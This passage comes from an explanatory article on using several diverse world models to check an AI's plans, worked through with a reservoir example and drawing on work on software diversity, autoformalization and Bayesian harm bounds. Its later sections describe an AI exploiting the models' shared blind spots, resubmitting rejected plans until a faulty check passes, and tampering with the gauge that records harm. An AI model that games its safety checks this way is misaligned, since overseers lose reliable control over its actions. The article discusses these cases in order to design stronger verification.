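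A modeling formalism may matter more than a programming language because it affects what the builder has to think about. Someone can finish writing the water-balance equation without asking whether a gate might jam, but to write an automaton they have to list each gate's states, and will probably think of failures as well as "working". This is a reason to expect different omissions from different formalisms, but none of these experiments tested it.

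### Different signals and different data

Designers of reactor protection systems often use functional diversity, in which separate channels do different jobs or sense different physical quantities. Suppose a coolant pump stops. One channel shuts down the reactor because the flow has dropped, and another because the temperature has risen. If an engineer specified the wrong limit for the flow, every program written from that specification will react too late, but the temperature channel can still shut down the reactor.

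Functional diversity can therefore protect against some errors in the requirements, which separately written programs for the same channel cannot. Bishop recommends it for this reason and warns that relying too much on diverse software may only produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so the systems don't need to vote. But if engineers choose all the signals by studying the same list of accidents, an accident missing from the list may not show up in any of those signals in time.

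Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, proposed a method that takes less work because it needs only one program. The program runs on several logically equivalent inputs, and a vote or a test then determines which output to use. This can help when a failure depends on the exact numbers in the input.

For example, rotating three radar points about the origin doesn't change whether they fit inside a circle of a given radius, but it does change their coordinates and therefore the rounding errors. A program that fails because of rounding may give the right answer after the rotation. But the coding agents' mistake about circles would remain, because rotating the points doesn't change the size of the circle through them. Similarly, a reservoir's owner could run the equation with one-hour steps and again with ten-minute steps. This might expose a numerical error, but both runs would still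 leave out the possibility that the gate jams.

For world models, data can also differ in a more useful way, because builders can learn from different records. Simply dividing one record between them doesn't help much, though. Suppose the owner has 40 years of records, and a certain kind of storm has a 5% chance of occurring in any year. If two builders both use all 40 years, the chance that neither has seen such a storm is

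0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

If each builder gets a different 20 years, each has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of not having seen one. The chance that neither has is 0.36 × 0.36, again 13%. Each builder knows less, and the two are just as likely to have the same gap. Both halves also come from the same gauge. To reduce the shared gap, the owner needs new data, such as records from another river.

### How abstract should each model be?

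A first-principles model starts from physical laws, such as the conservation of water. A mechanistic model describes the parts of a system, such as gates, motors and a reservoir, and how they affect each other. A statistical model fits patterns in past observations. These types tend to fail for different reasons. A first-principles model may need quantities that nobody has measured, a mechanistic model may leave out some parts, and a statistical model may rely on records that the future doesn't resemble.

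Dalrymple and colleagues draw a related distinction among six levels of world model, ranked by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column gives examples of these levels for the reservoir.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the AI and its training data | An AI that learned to run the gates by imitating operators |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts the water level |
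| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models from science | A network that proposes many models of the river and should take the water-balance equation seriously |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | A program with inflow, gates and gate faults, audited by hydrologists |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws | An automaton that provably allows for every physically possible change in level |
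| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof that the AI never orders both gates shut when the gauge reads above 9.5 m |

The levels don't measure how different two models are. Two Level 3 models could have all the same omissions if the same experts audited both. A high-level model also still needs data. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even with perfect physics, you can't determine whether a molecule is toxic unless you also know facts about human cells. Similarly, you can't work out from the conservation of water how much silt is in the reservoir.

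A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows for everything the detailed model can do. If the water in the reservoir can go from level x to level y in an hour, the automaton must be able to go from the band containing x to the band containing y. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can be easier to verify but less accurate.

Suppose the automaton's bands are half a meter wide. The water starts at 9.4 m, both gates work, and the level rises 9 cm an hour. The automaton records only that the water is between 9.0 and 9.5 m. Since water in any band could already be near the top, the automaton's prediction is that the level may have entered the next band after one hour and may be above 10.0 m after two. The equation gives 9.58 m after two hours. With bands 1 cm wide, the automaton would correctly put the level between 9.94 and 9.95 m after six hours, but it would need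 fifty times as many bands.

A builder can also make the automaton too dependent on the equation. A proof that the automaton is a sound abstraction of the water-balance equation guarantees that the automaton allows whatever the equation predicts. If the equation uses the wrong surface area, the automaton will allow the resulting wrong predictions. For the automaton to provide separate evidence, its builder has to base it on the reservoir itself rather than on someone else's model.

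### Code or a trained network?

World models written as code and world models learned from data also tend to fail in different places. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared them on three small simulated worlds with known rules, including a software team's backlog and a queue of patients.

A language model received the rules of each world in plain language and wrote a program to simulate it. The researchers accepted a program if it had the right form and ran without violating invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. They could also have another model review the program. The accepted programs matched the true world exactly in all 24 test runs of 20 steps each.

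When a language model instead predicted each next state directly, it got none of the 24 runs completely right. Small errors accumulate over such a run. The researchers also trained a neural network on 10,000 examples. On test questions far outside its training range, the network was right 0% of the time, while the programs were right 100% of the time.

The comparison favors code because the program's author received the rules, while the network had to infer them. Schwoebel and colleagues also developed the framework they were testing. They acknowledge that their checks don't prove that a program follows the rules. With a small language model, every program passed the checks, but none handled every case correctly. If the rules are wrong, the program will be wrong too.

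The two approaches could still complement each other, as the water-balance equation and the statistical model do. But both are likely to miss anything that is in neither the rules nor the records.

A change of formalism can leave a gap in the data unfilled, as an example in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) shows. A warehouse robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants a verifier to mark such routes as uncertified. He also proposes that language models turn a robot's observations into programs in PRISM, a language for models that a computer can check. Such a program would be easier to verify than a neural network, but the same observations would give the language model no more reason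 to include the forklifts.

### Can diversity be scored?

US nuclear regulators have tried to answer the question "how much diversity is enough?" Earlier guidance listed many kinds of diversity without saying which combinations were acceptable, and companies tended to fall back on using different people. The NRC therefore commissioned a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published in 2010 as NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, or NUREG/CR-7007. It sorts strategies by technology:

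| Strategy | Main difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fundamentally different technologies | A digital system with an analog backup, as at Sizewell in England |
| B | Different approaches within one technology | Microprocessors and programmable logic chips, as at Olkiluoto in Finland |
| C | Different architectures within one approach | Two kinds of microprocessor |

The standard form of each strategy also requires different design companies and sensors for different physical quantities, among other things.

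For designs that don't fit one of these strategies, the researchers developed a score based on 25 criteria in seven groups. They gave each criterion a weight according to its rank within its group, following the NRC's 1994 guidance. The group for signals, for example, has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sensing different quantities through different physical effects | 0.500 |
| Sensing different quantities through the same physical effect | 0.333 |
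| Sensing the same quantity with a separate set of similar sensors | 0.167 |

Each group also has a weight based on how often 15 existing strategies used its criteria. The strategies came from nuclear plants, other industries, and research and regulatory positions abroad. They used the three signal criteria 39 times out of a possible 45, so that group's weight is 0.867. They used the four criteria about equipment manufacturers only 15 times out of a possible 60, which gives a weight of 0.25.

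A design's result in each of the seven groups is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, multiplied by the group's weight. Its score is the total of the seven results divided by 2.71, the average for the 15 strategies. A score of at least 1 counts as enough diversity. In one example, a design gets 0.200 for function, 0.478 for the teams that built it, 0.145 for signals, 0.440 for program logic and nothing for the other groups. The total is 1.26, which gives a score of 0.47, so the design needs more diversity.

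None of these numbers comes from data on how often systems fail together. The researchers assumed that engineers use the kinds of diversity that work, but engineers may also choose what is cheap or what a regulator already accepts. The passing score is an average, so some of the strategies behind it must fall below it. There are also small inconsistencies, such as 16 recorded uses of some criteria among 15 strategies. The researchers checked the threshold against a typical backup system from Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer. It scored 1.07, which they found reassuring because the NRC had approved systems of this kind, but this checks the threshold only against the NRC's judgment, not against failure data.

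The score therefore mostly shows how closely a design follows common practice. NRC staff say their review guidance refers to the study. The study's most useful advice for world models may be that designers using the score should justify each difference by the shared failure it is meant to prevent. For example, an owner worried about the old survey needs different data, and won't get much protection from a different programming language.

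### Three reservoir models and a missing storm

The three models of the reservoir differ in formalism, data and level of abstraction. In the table, an error counts as removed if at least one model avoids it, because comparing the models could then reveal it.

| Axis | Shared error removed | Shared error left |
|---|---|---|
| Formalism: an equation, a statistical model and an automaton | Gates that always obey, because the automaton lists their faults | A danger that no builder thought of, such as a landslide into the water |
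| Data: a survey, gauge records and gate repair records | The outdated surface area, because the statistical model doesn't use it | A faulty level gauge, if every model starts from its reading |
| Abstraction: exact levels, past patterns and bands | A rare sequence of gate faults, because a computer can search them all in the automaton | A 10.0 m limit that is too high because the dam has sunk |

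Suppose warm rain falls on deep snow upstream, which has not happened since records began. The snow melts and raises the inflow to 250 cubic meters per second, compared with 150 from the rain alone. With both gates open, the level rises 27 cm an hour, passing 10.0 m after about two and a quarter hours and reaching 11.02 m after six.

The equation still gives 9.94 m, because its inflow comes from a forecast based on past storms. The statistical model has no example of rain on snow and predicts a similar level. The automaton can represent every combination of gate faults, but its builder took the fastest possible rise from the same records, so even with narrow bands it clears the plan when both gates work. The three models differ in formalism and level of abstraction, and each uses some data of its own, but they all depend on the same history of storms. Records from a snowier valley might have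 helped more than a fourth formalism.

### What forcing costs

Builders who are forced to use a particular language or formalism may produce worse versions than those who can choose freely. Bishop reports that programs written in assembler, a low-level language, had the most faults. Requiring every team to use a different language could force one team to use a fault-prone language. A hydrologist who has to write an automaton for the first time may make mistakes they would never have made in an equation.

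The covariance result implies that an owner who can't tell which of two methods is better should use both. But if the owner has good evidence that one method is much better, they may do better with two models built by that method, or with one model and more testing.

The versions also become harder to compare as they become more different. Bishop gives the example of two trains that need the same stretch of track. One program may stop the first train and another may stop the second. Both answers are safe, but the railway has to choose one and apply it consistently. Designers deal with this by adding points where all the programs must compare results before continuing. Every program then has to calculate the same quantities at those points, which limits how different the designs can be.

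The reservoir's models have a similar problem. The owner can convert the equation's 9.94 m into a band to compare it with the automaton, but with half-meter bands, 9.55 m would fall in the same band, so the conversion could hide an error of 39 cm. The owner could ask for narrower bands, but might then have to give up searching every sequence of gate faults, which was the reason for building an automaton.

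## How are two world models compared, and what does a disagreement mean?

The simplest way to compare two world models is to give both the same situations and measure how far apart their predictions are. Stronger methods search for situations where the models differ, or prove something about every situation at once. When the models disagree, one may be wrong. But they may also be predicting different things, someone may have translated badly between them, or both predictions may lie close to a limit.

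### From sample storms to proofs

In back-to-back testing, a simple way to compare two versions, programmers run both on the same inputs and investigate any difference larger than a chosen tolerance. *Using Back-to-Back Testing for a Regression Test and Porting* (Vouk, 1990) examines the method as a way to check programs after they have been changed or moved to another computer. It is attractive for world models because nobody has to know the right answers, but it shows nothing about situations that nobody tried.

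Suppose model A gives the reservoir a fixed area of 2 km². Model B has the same area at a water level of 9.4 m but adds 0.5 km² for every meter the water rises, because the banks slope. In the six-hour storm with both gates open, A predicts a level of 9.94 m and B predicts 9.91 m, which agree within a tolerance of 5 cm. If the inflow is 250 cubic meters a second instead of 150, they predict 11.02 m and 10.78 m, which differ by 24 cm.

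They also disagree about whether the water stays within 10.0 m, but only if the inflow is between about 156 and 160 cubic meters a second. If testers pick inflows at random between 0 and 400, about one test in a hundred will fall in that range.

A computer can search for such cases instead. It starts from one storm, slightly changes the inflow, the duration or the gate settings, keeps any change that widens the gap between the predictions, and repeats. The owner could also have it look for any storm in which only one model predicts that the plan is safe. Both models have to run fast enough for thousands of trials, and somebody has to decide what the search may vary. If neither model includes gate faults, the search can't test them. It can also miss a very small region of disagreement, like the patch of failures that Ammann and Knight had to map in steps of a millionth.

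If the models use different formalisms, these methods work only after someone has put both into a common vocabulary. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) points out that correct formal versions of one statement can differ in their names, structure and level of abstraction. Matching names is not enough, because two models can use the same name for different things. In the equation, "gate open" may mean that the AI ordered the gate to open, while in the automaton it means that the gate is actually open. Anyone who treats the two as the same will see a contradiction whenever a gate jams. Comparing only what both models contain is also risky, because it would leave out the gate faults, the main difference between them.

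With a mapping in place, a prover can check whether the automaton is a sound abstraction of the equation, meaning that it allows every step the equation can produce. Unlike a test, this covers every input in a stated range. In the rain-on-snow storm, for example, the equation accepts an inflow of 250 cubic meters a second, but the automaton allows only rises no faster than those on record. The check finds this disagreement only if whoever sets the range thinks to include that inflow. The proof then fails, and the prover can identify the step that the automaton doesn't allow, a rise of 27 cm in an hour.

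The proof works in only one direction. An automaton that allows every move is a sound abstraction of any model, but no plan would pass a check against it. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to allow for more than can really happen, where feasible. So if only the automaton gives a warning, there may be no mistake. But if the equation predicts a level that the automaton rules out, one of the models or the mapping is wrong.

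For safety specifications, a solver can check whether two formulas F and G are equivalent. A solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. It searches for a situation in which exactly one of the formulas is true:

(F and not G) or (G and not F)

If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent. Suppose one specification requires the water to stay at or below 10.0 m at every moment, and the other requires this only at each hourly reading. The solver might return levels of 9.95 m at 2:00, 10.05 m at 2:30 and 9.95 m at 3:00.

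A solver may run out of time, and failing to prove two formulas equivalent doesn't show that they differ. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduces a second equivalence check because the first missed too many equivalent pairs. A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how large a difference is. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) therefore measures what percentage of the situations allowed by a reference formula are also allowed by a generated one. In one case it was only 2%.

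### 9.98 m and 10.02 m

Suppose one model predicts that the reservoir will peak at 9.98 m and another predicts 10.02 m. The 4 cm difference is probably smaller than either model's usual error. But the limit is 10.0 m, so the plan passes under the first model and fails under the second, even though neither builder has made a mistake.

*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) described this difficulty for programs. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so two correct programs that do a calculation in a different order can get slightly different results. If each version then compares its result with a threshold, they are not guaranteed to make the same decision. The textbook *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation* treats this as a fundamental limit on voting as a way to detect errors.

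The results of two programs may differ only in the last digit, so a threshold rarely falls between them. The results of two world models differ by much more. If peak levels are spread evenly over the meter around the limit, two models that always differ by 4 cm will give different verdicts in 4% of storms.

A small difference between two models can also grow after one of them crosses a threshold. Suppose operators open an emergency spillway when the water reaches 10.0 m, and it releases another 100 cubic meters a second. Inflow and outflow are otherwise equal. In the first model the level stays at 9.98 m. In the second it starts at 10.02 m, so the spillway opens and the water falls 18 cm an hour, to 9.12 m after five hours. Someone who compared only the final levels would see a difference of 86 cm and look for an error that isn't there. Ammann and Knight noted that copies of a single program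 can similarly follow different paths when they receive slightly different data.

Rounding to the nearest 10 cm would make both predictions 10.0 m, but it would turn 10.04 m and 10.06 m into 10.0 m and 10.1 m, so it only moves the threshold. A safety margin also moves the threshold, but to a place where disagreement does less harm. If the owner accepts only plans that stay below 9.9 m, predictions of 9.88 m and 9.92 m still lead to different verdicts. But if both models are accurate to within a few centimeters, the water would stay within the real limit whichever verdict the owner followed.

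### Three translations of one answer

Amazon's Bedrock platform includes a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares several formal translations of the same text. Companies can use it to catch a chatbot's wrong answers about company rules, such as an airline's refund policy. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

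Language models first translate the company's policy into a list of variables and logical rules, which experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in Amazon's tests) each use those variables to translate the question and answer into a premise and a conclusion. Suppose a senior with $35.40 asks about visiting a park in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this isn't enough. The premise contains the age group, the season and the budget, and the conclusion is that the visitor can't enter.

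A solver then works out what share of the translations imply each claim. If two translations imply that the visitor can't enter and one implies that the visitor can, the claims score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, the system accepts only claims that all three translations imply. Otherwise, it reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows two of the translations with a situation that fits only one of them.

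Agreement at this stage shows only that the models read the text the same way. The solver still has to check the claim against the policy. In the park example, the solver found that the visitor could get in for $35.34 by buying discounted credits first, so the chatbot's answer, which two Claude models had judged valid, didn't follow from the rules.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 questions with answers, three times each. The last row of the table follows from their counts.

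| | One translation | At least two of three agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved, out of 1,131 | 317 | 191 | 169 |
| Other answers wrongly approved, out of 558 | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| "Soundness" | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.6% |

Amazon's advertised soundness of over 99% is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that never approved anything would score 100%. When all three translations had to agree, the service approved only 15% of the valid answers, and about one in eighteen of its approvals was wrong. An and colleagues consider the low approval rate acceptable because a company can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person.

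Requiring agreement reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut total approvals from 344 to 179. Discarding that many approvals at random would have left about 14 wrong ones. Requiring agreement did somewhat better, though the difference between 14 and 10 could be chance.

The gain was probably modest in part because all three translations rely on the same formal version of the policy, which nobody had corrected for this test. In a separate test with an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the formal version. Wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45%. That test had only 62 cases, and the people making the corrections had already seen some of them.

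Amazon's researchers tested their own product on data they haven't published in full. They produced most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition from a correct answer, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

Disagreements between the translations often had causes other than the chatbot's answer. Some policy models had variables with overlapping meanings, so the language models could express the same answer in different ways. Letting a language model revise its answer up to five times got only about a quarter of these cases approved. An and colleagues found that fixing the policy model was more effective.

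### Choosing the translation that others match

Researchers also use equivalence to choose among translations. In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) had language models translate each mathematical problem several times, then used automated provers to group equivalent translations. They gave translations from larger groups higher scores.

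One problem asks for the product of 6 and the recurring decimal 0.666…, which is 4. In two of four translations, GPT-4 correctly wrote the decimal as 2/3. In the others it wrote 0.66 and 0.6666. The two correct translations are equivalent and each wrong one matches no other translation, so the largest group of equivalent translations is correct. If GPT-4 had usually written 0.67, the largest group would have been wrong.

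Even here, the provers could not compare the two correct translations unaided, because the translations used different letters for their variables. If two statements have ten variables each, the variables can be paired up in over 3.6 million ways, so Li and colleagues sometimes try only the pairings with the most similar names.

A correct translation can also be equivalent to a useless one. Provers treat the correct version of this problem as equivalent to "4 = 4", which has nothing to do with decimals. To catch this, Li and colleagues translate each candidate back into English and compare the result with the original. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, also turn the English back into logic and check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the method looks for the translation step that caused the difference.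 But the second formal version is derived from the first, so both can contain the same misreading. If the first version limits the water only at hourly readings, accurate translations into English and back into logic will do the same.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) compares versions that have less in common, checking a language model's formula against one that a conventional program derives from the sentence's grammar. Using two language models may offer less protection against shared errors. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems, combines separate translations by two models with expert review, but lists shared misinterpretations among the errors that may remain.

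Equivalence may be the wrong test for safety specifications. Acar and Goldweber (2026) argue in *Safe Autoformalization* that a rule somebody will enforce only has to be strict enough. Their example is the requirement that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated". One candidate formula requires an exchange of certificates and a signed token, another requires only the certificates, and a third accepts any valid credential. No two are equivalent, but a solver can rank them by strictness.

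Their method starts with a strict formula and moves to weaker ones. At each step, a language model judges whether the cases that the weaker formula would newly allow still meet the requirement. The search stops at the weakest formula that passes. A second search finds the strictest formula that the requirement guarantees, which other people can safely rely on. The requirement is ambiguous about any case that the second formula allows and the first doesn't. For the reservoir, the first search might end at "within 10.0 m at every moment" and the second at "within 10.0 m at every hourly reading". The difference shows the owner that they need to decide whether the water may rise above the limit between readings.

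Acar and Goldweber tested this on 20 security requirements from Amazon, with experts judging the results. Choosing the largest group of equivalent formulas gave an unsafe rule in five cases, while their method gave none. With so few cases, their method's true rate of unsafe rules could be as high as about 14%. In a set of 152 requirements, they confirmed three unsafe choices, but there may be more because they inspected only the choices that another language model had flagged.

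### Who decides when the models differ?

A majority vote works best when the versions do the same job and make scattered mistakes. Voting on numerical predictions also requires a definition of agreement. With a tolerance of 5 cm, 9.98 m agrees with both 9.94 m and 10.02 m, but those two don't agree with each other. A wider tolerance makes a majority easier to find, but it also lets two similar wrong answers outvote the right one more easily. On jammed gates, the equation and the statistical model would outvote the automaton.

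*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) found that consensus can make results much worse. Ten fairly small language models each suggested ten repairs for every one of 525 bugs in Java programs. For each bug, the researchers then selected ten of the hundred suggestions and counted the bug as fixed if at least one of them passed the tests.

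| Suggestions selected | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Those most similar to the other suggestions | 22 or 25, depending on the measure of similarity |
| The first from each model | 97 |
| Those that differ most from each other | Up to 167 |
| The best possible selection | 205 |

The models often produced similar wrong repairs, so selecting by similarity favored these over the correct ones. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the "popularity trap." The best single model fixed 112 bugs.

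This result is a reason for caution about consensus, but it doesn't test voting directly. The researchers compared the programs' text instead of their behavior, so two repairs that behave identically could count as different. A selection of ten near-copies also leaves few distinct repairs to test, which favors diverse selections. A diverse selection only helps if something can pick out the right answer. The researchers had tests for that, but the owner of a reservoir may have nothing comparable.

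The owner could instead reject any plan that at least one model predicts will be unsafe. This can support a formal guarantee, but it causes more false alarms and requires a safe alternative to the rejected plan. If one model predicts that the reservoir will overflow unless the gates open, and another predicts that opening them will flood a town downstream, neither choice is clearly the cautious one.

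Human review takes longer, but a reviewer can find out why the models differ if given more than the two verdicts. For example, a hydrologist who was shown a specific storm on which models A and B diverge, and the step where they diverge, would find that the models use different surface areas.

Once the cause is known, a new measurement may settle the disagreement. Models A and B have the same area at 9.4 m, but at 10.0 m A still has 2 km² and B has 2.3 km². A survey of the banks would show which is closer, without waiting for a storm. A disagreement between 9.98 m and 10.02 m is harder to settle by measurement. If the gauge is accurate only to within 5 cm, a single reading can't show which prediction was better.

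## What guarantee follows from checking a plan against several models?

If an owner accepts a plan only when every model predicts that it is safe, an unsafe plan is accepted only if every model fails to predict the danger. The protection this gives depends on how often all the models fail to predict the same danger and on how many plans the AI tries.

### Three rules for accepting a plan

Say that a model approves a plan if the verifier, using that model, finds that the chance of a flood is below 1%. Suppose the owner has added probabilities of gate faults to the automaton, and the three reservoir models give these results for one plan:

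| Model | Chance of a flood | Owner's confidence that this model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 0.1% | 50% |
| Statistical model | 0.2% | 40% |
| Automaton | 6% | 10% |

The owner refuses this plan if it has to pass under every model, but accepts it if a majority is enough. The owner could also average the three results, weighted by confidence in each model. That average is 0.73%, so the plan passes, but with equal weights it would be 2.1% and the plan would fail.

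If every model must approve a plan, only one model has to catch each danger, whereas a majority vote among three requires two. Averaging across the models can fail even when one of them is exactly right, because a small weight on that model can hide a large danger. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to be based on either a set of models, which suits requiring every model's approval, or a distribution over models, which suits averaging.

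### One plan for several possible worlds

Computer scientists have studied how to find a plan that works in every model. A Markov decision process, or MDP, gives the probability of each next state after each action. A multiple-environment MDP has several versions of these probabilities, and the planner doesn't know which one is real. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) describes the goal as one strategy with guarantees in all the environments. In the related robust MDP, the probabilities can usually vary within set limits at every step.

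There may be no single strategy that works in every environment, even if each environment has one that works there. For example, one model may predict disaster if the dam's gates are opened, and another if they are kept shut. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) proves that a single strategy exists if success only has to be possible in each environment, because the planner can choose at random among the strategies for the individual environments. For the dam, the planner would toss a coin to decide whether to open the gates, with a 50% chance of disaster.

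A strategy that reacts to events can do better. The AI could open one gate slightly, watch the river downstream and then decide. According to *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the best strategies may need unlimited memory and some random choices, while an ordinary MDP needs neither. But all these guarantees assume that the real world is one of the listed environments.

### Keeping only the plausible models

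*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise between trusting the average of several models and trusting the one that predicts the most harm. The paper considers models based on different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A vote among them fails if the correct model is in the minority. Relying on the model that predicts the most harm is safe, but gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a plausible one.

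They therefore use Bayes' rule to update each theory's probability as data come in:

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of the data under that theory

They then rank the theories by probability and discard the least plausible, keeping a theory only if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The highest chance of harm among the remaining theories serves as the bound. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds this bound.

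Suppose the owner gives each reservoir model a starting probability of one third and accepts a 3% risk that the bound fails. Then α has to be below 1%. If years of records change the probabilities to 60%, 38% and 2%, the automaton stays on the list, and the 6% chance of a flood it predicts is enough to block the plan. If the automaton's probability fell to 0.5%, the owner would discard it.

The result doesn't require independent observations, so it can apply to a reservoir's records. But the true theory has to be on the list from the start. None of the three models allows for rain on deep snow, so the bound doesn't cover that storm, no matter how many years of records the owner has. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations instead of one theory that is right about everything.

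One test of the idea used a game in which an AI repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. The AI starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. When α was close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, the rule blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the rule performed about as well as a weighted average.

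A 95% guarantee in this game needs an α below about 0.00005 (5% ÷ 1,024), which is in the range where the rule is overcautious. At higher values of α, the rule still overestimated the danger more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for actions that weren't very dangerous. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, it usually underestimated the danger when α was large.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an AI that tampers with the record of harm. As long as the reservoir's gauge works, "the water is above 10.0 m" and "the gauge reads above 10.0 m" fit the data equally well. If the AI breaks the gauge, the second theory, which is wrong, will fit the data better. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay on the list until the first tampering. If tampering counts as harm under the correct theory, the rule could then block it.

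### When the models miss the same plans

Suppose each of three models misses 1 unsafe plan in 100. If they miss plans independently, all three miss the same plan only once in a million. Engineers often use a simple formula to allow for shared failures. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a guide to reliability software, describes its basic assumption, which is that components can fail alone but all fail together when a common cause occurs. The beta factor, β, is the share of each component's failures that come from the common cause. If each of n models misses a fraction p of unsafe plans, the chance that all of them miss a plan is about

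βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and β at 20%, the first term is 0.002, or 1 in 500, and more models can't reduce it.

| Models that must all approve | Unsafe plans accepted per million, if independent | Unsafe plans accepted per million, if 20% of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,064 |
| 3 | 1 | 2,000.5 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 2,000.0 |

A second model helps a lot, but a fourth makes almost no difference. Averaging correlated models has similarly diminishing returns. Reducing the shared part of the models' errors from 20% to 10% would halve the number of unsafe plans accepted.

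The formula assumes that every model has the same weakness, so a fourth model without that weakness could help far more than the table indicates. The formula leaves out causes of error that affect only some of the models, such as a gate fault that the equation and the statistical model miss but the automaton detects. The 20% figure is invented for this example.

### When the AI searches for a plan

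The table assumes that the AI proposes one unsafe plan. An AI that searches for a good plan may consider thousands. Suppose 1,000 of its candidates are unsafe, and whether the models miss one candidate is independent of whether they miss another. The chance that at least one gets past all three models is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

With ten unsafe candidates, it would be about 2%. If the three models' misses were fully independent, it would be 0.1% even with 1,000 candidates.

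If the candidates resemble each other, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is lower, because the models tend to pass or reject them together. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 pass or none do, and the chance is back to 0.2%. A real search would probably fall somewhere in between.

One unsafe plan among thousands of approved ones would be unlikely to do harm if the AI chose at random, but the AI chooses the plan it expects to earn the most reward. Suppose the owner sells hydroelectric power and rewards the AI for keeping the water high. An unsafe plan that gets past the models may keep the water higher than any safe plan does, in which case the AI will choose it. The same conflict exists in Bengio and colleagues' game, where the highest rewards cause explosions. They also ask how to stop an AI from learning to exploit errors in the program that estimates the risk.

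If the owner makes the AI commit to one plan before the models check it, an unsafe plan has a 1 in 500 chance of passing. If the AI can instead revise rejected plans until one passes, it is using the models' rejections to search for unsafe plans that they mistakenly approve.

### Safety arguments with two legs

The owner can combine the models' approval with other evidence. In a multi-legged argument, two or more lines of reasoning, called legs, support the same safety claim. British engineers used such an argument for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) calculated how much a second leg can add in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*.

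Each leg of the argument combines evidence with an assumption. For example, if a system handles 4,603 demands without failing, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, assuming the test demands are like the real ones. If they are only 99% sure of that assumption, their doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can't bring that doubt below 1%.

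Let a be the doubt that remains when the assumption is true, and p the chance that the assumption is false. If we pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, then

doubt with one leg ≤ a(1 − p) + p

If a and p are both 10%, the doubt is at most 19%, so confidence is at least 81%. With a second leg of the same quality, the doubt is at most a(1 − r) + r, where r is the chance that both assumptions are false. This bound assumes that two sound legs are no more convincing than one.

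| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as with independence) | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

Combining different kinds of evidence can raise confidence further. Suppose testing is combined with a mathematical proof that leaves no doubt if its assumption is true. With the same figures, confidence rises to 98.1% if the assumptions behind the testing and the proof are independent. If there is a 5% chance that both are false, confidence is 94.5%.

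Bloomfield and Littlewood think the assumptions are unlikely to be independent. Engineers who discover that their tests were unrealistic may also doubt that they understood the system well enough to write the specification for the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world could check each other's results, but were still overconfident about their accuracy.

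For the reservoir, one leg could be the three models' approval and another the record of similar plans that operators have carried out without a flood. Both legs may fail if old storms are a poor guide to new ones. A leg based on testing the gates and measuring the dam would have less in common with the models.

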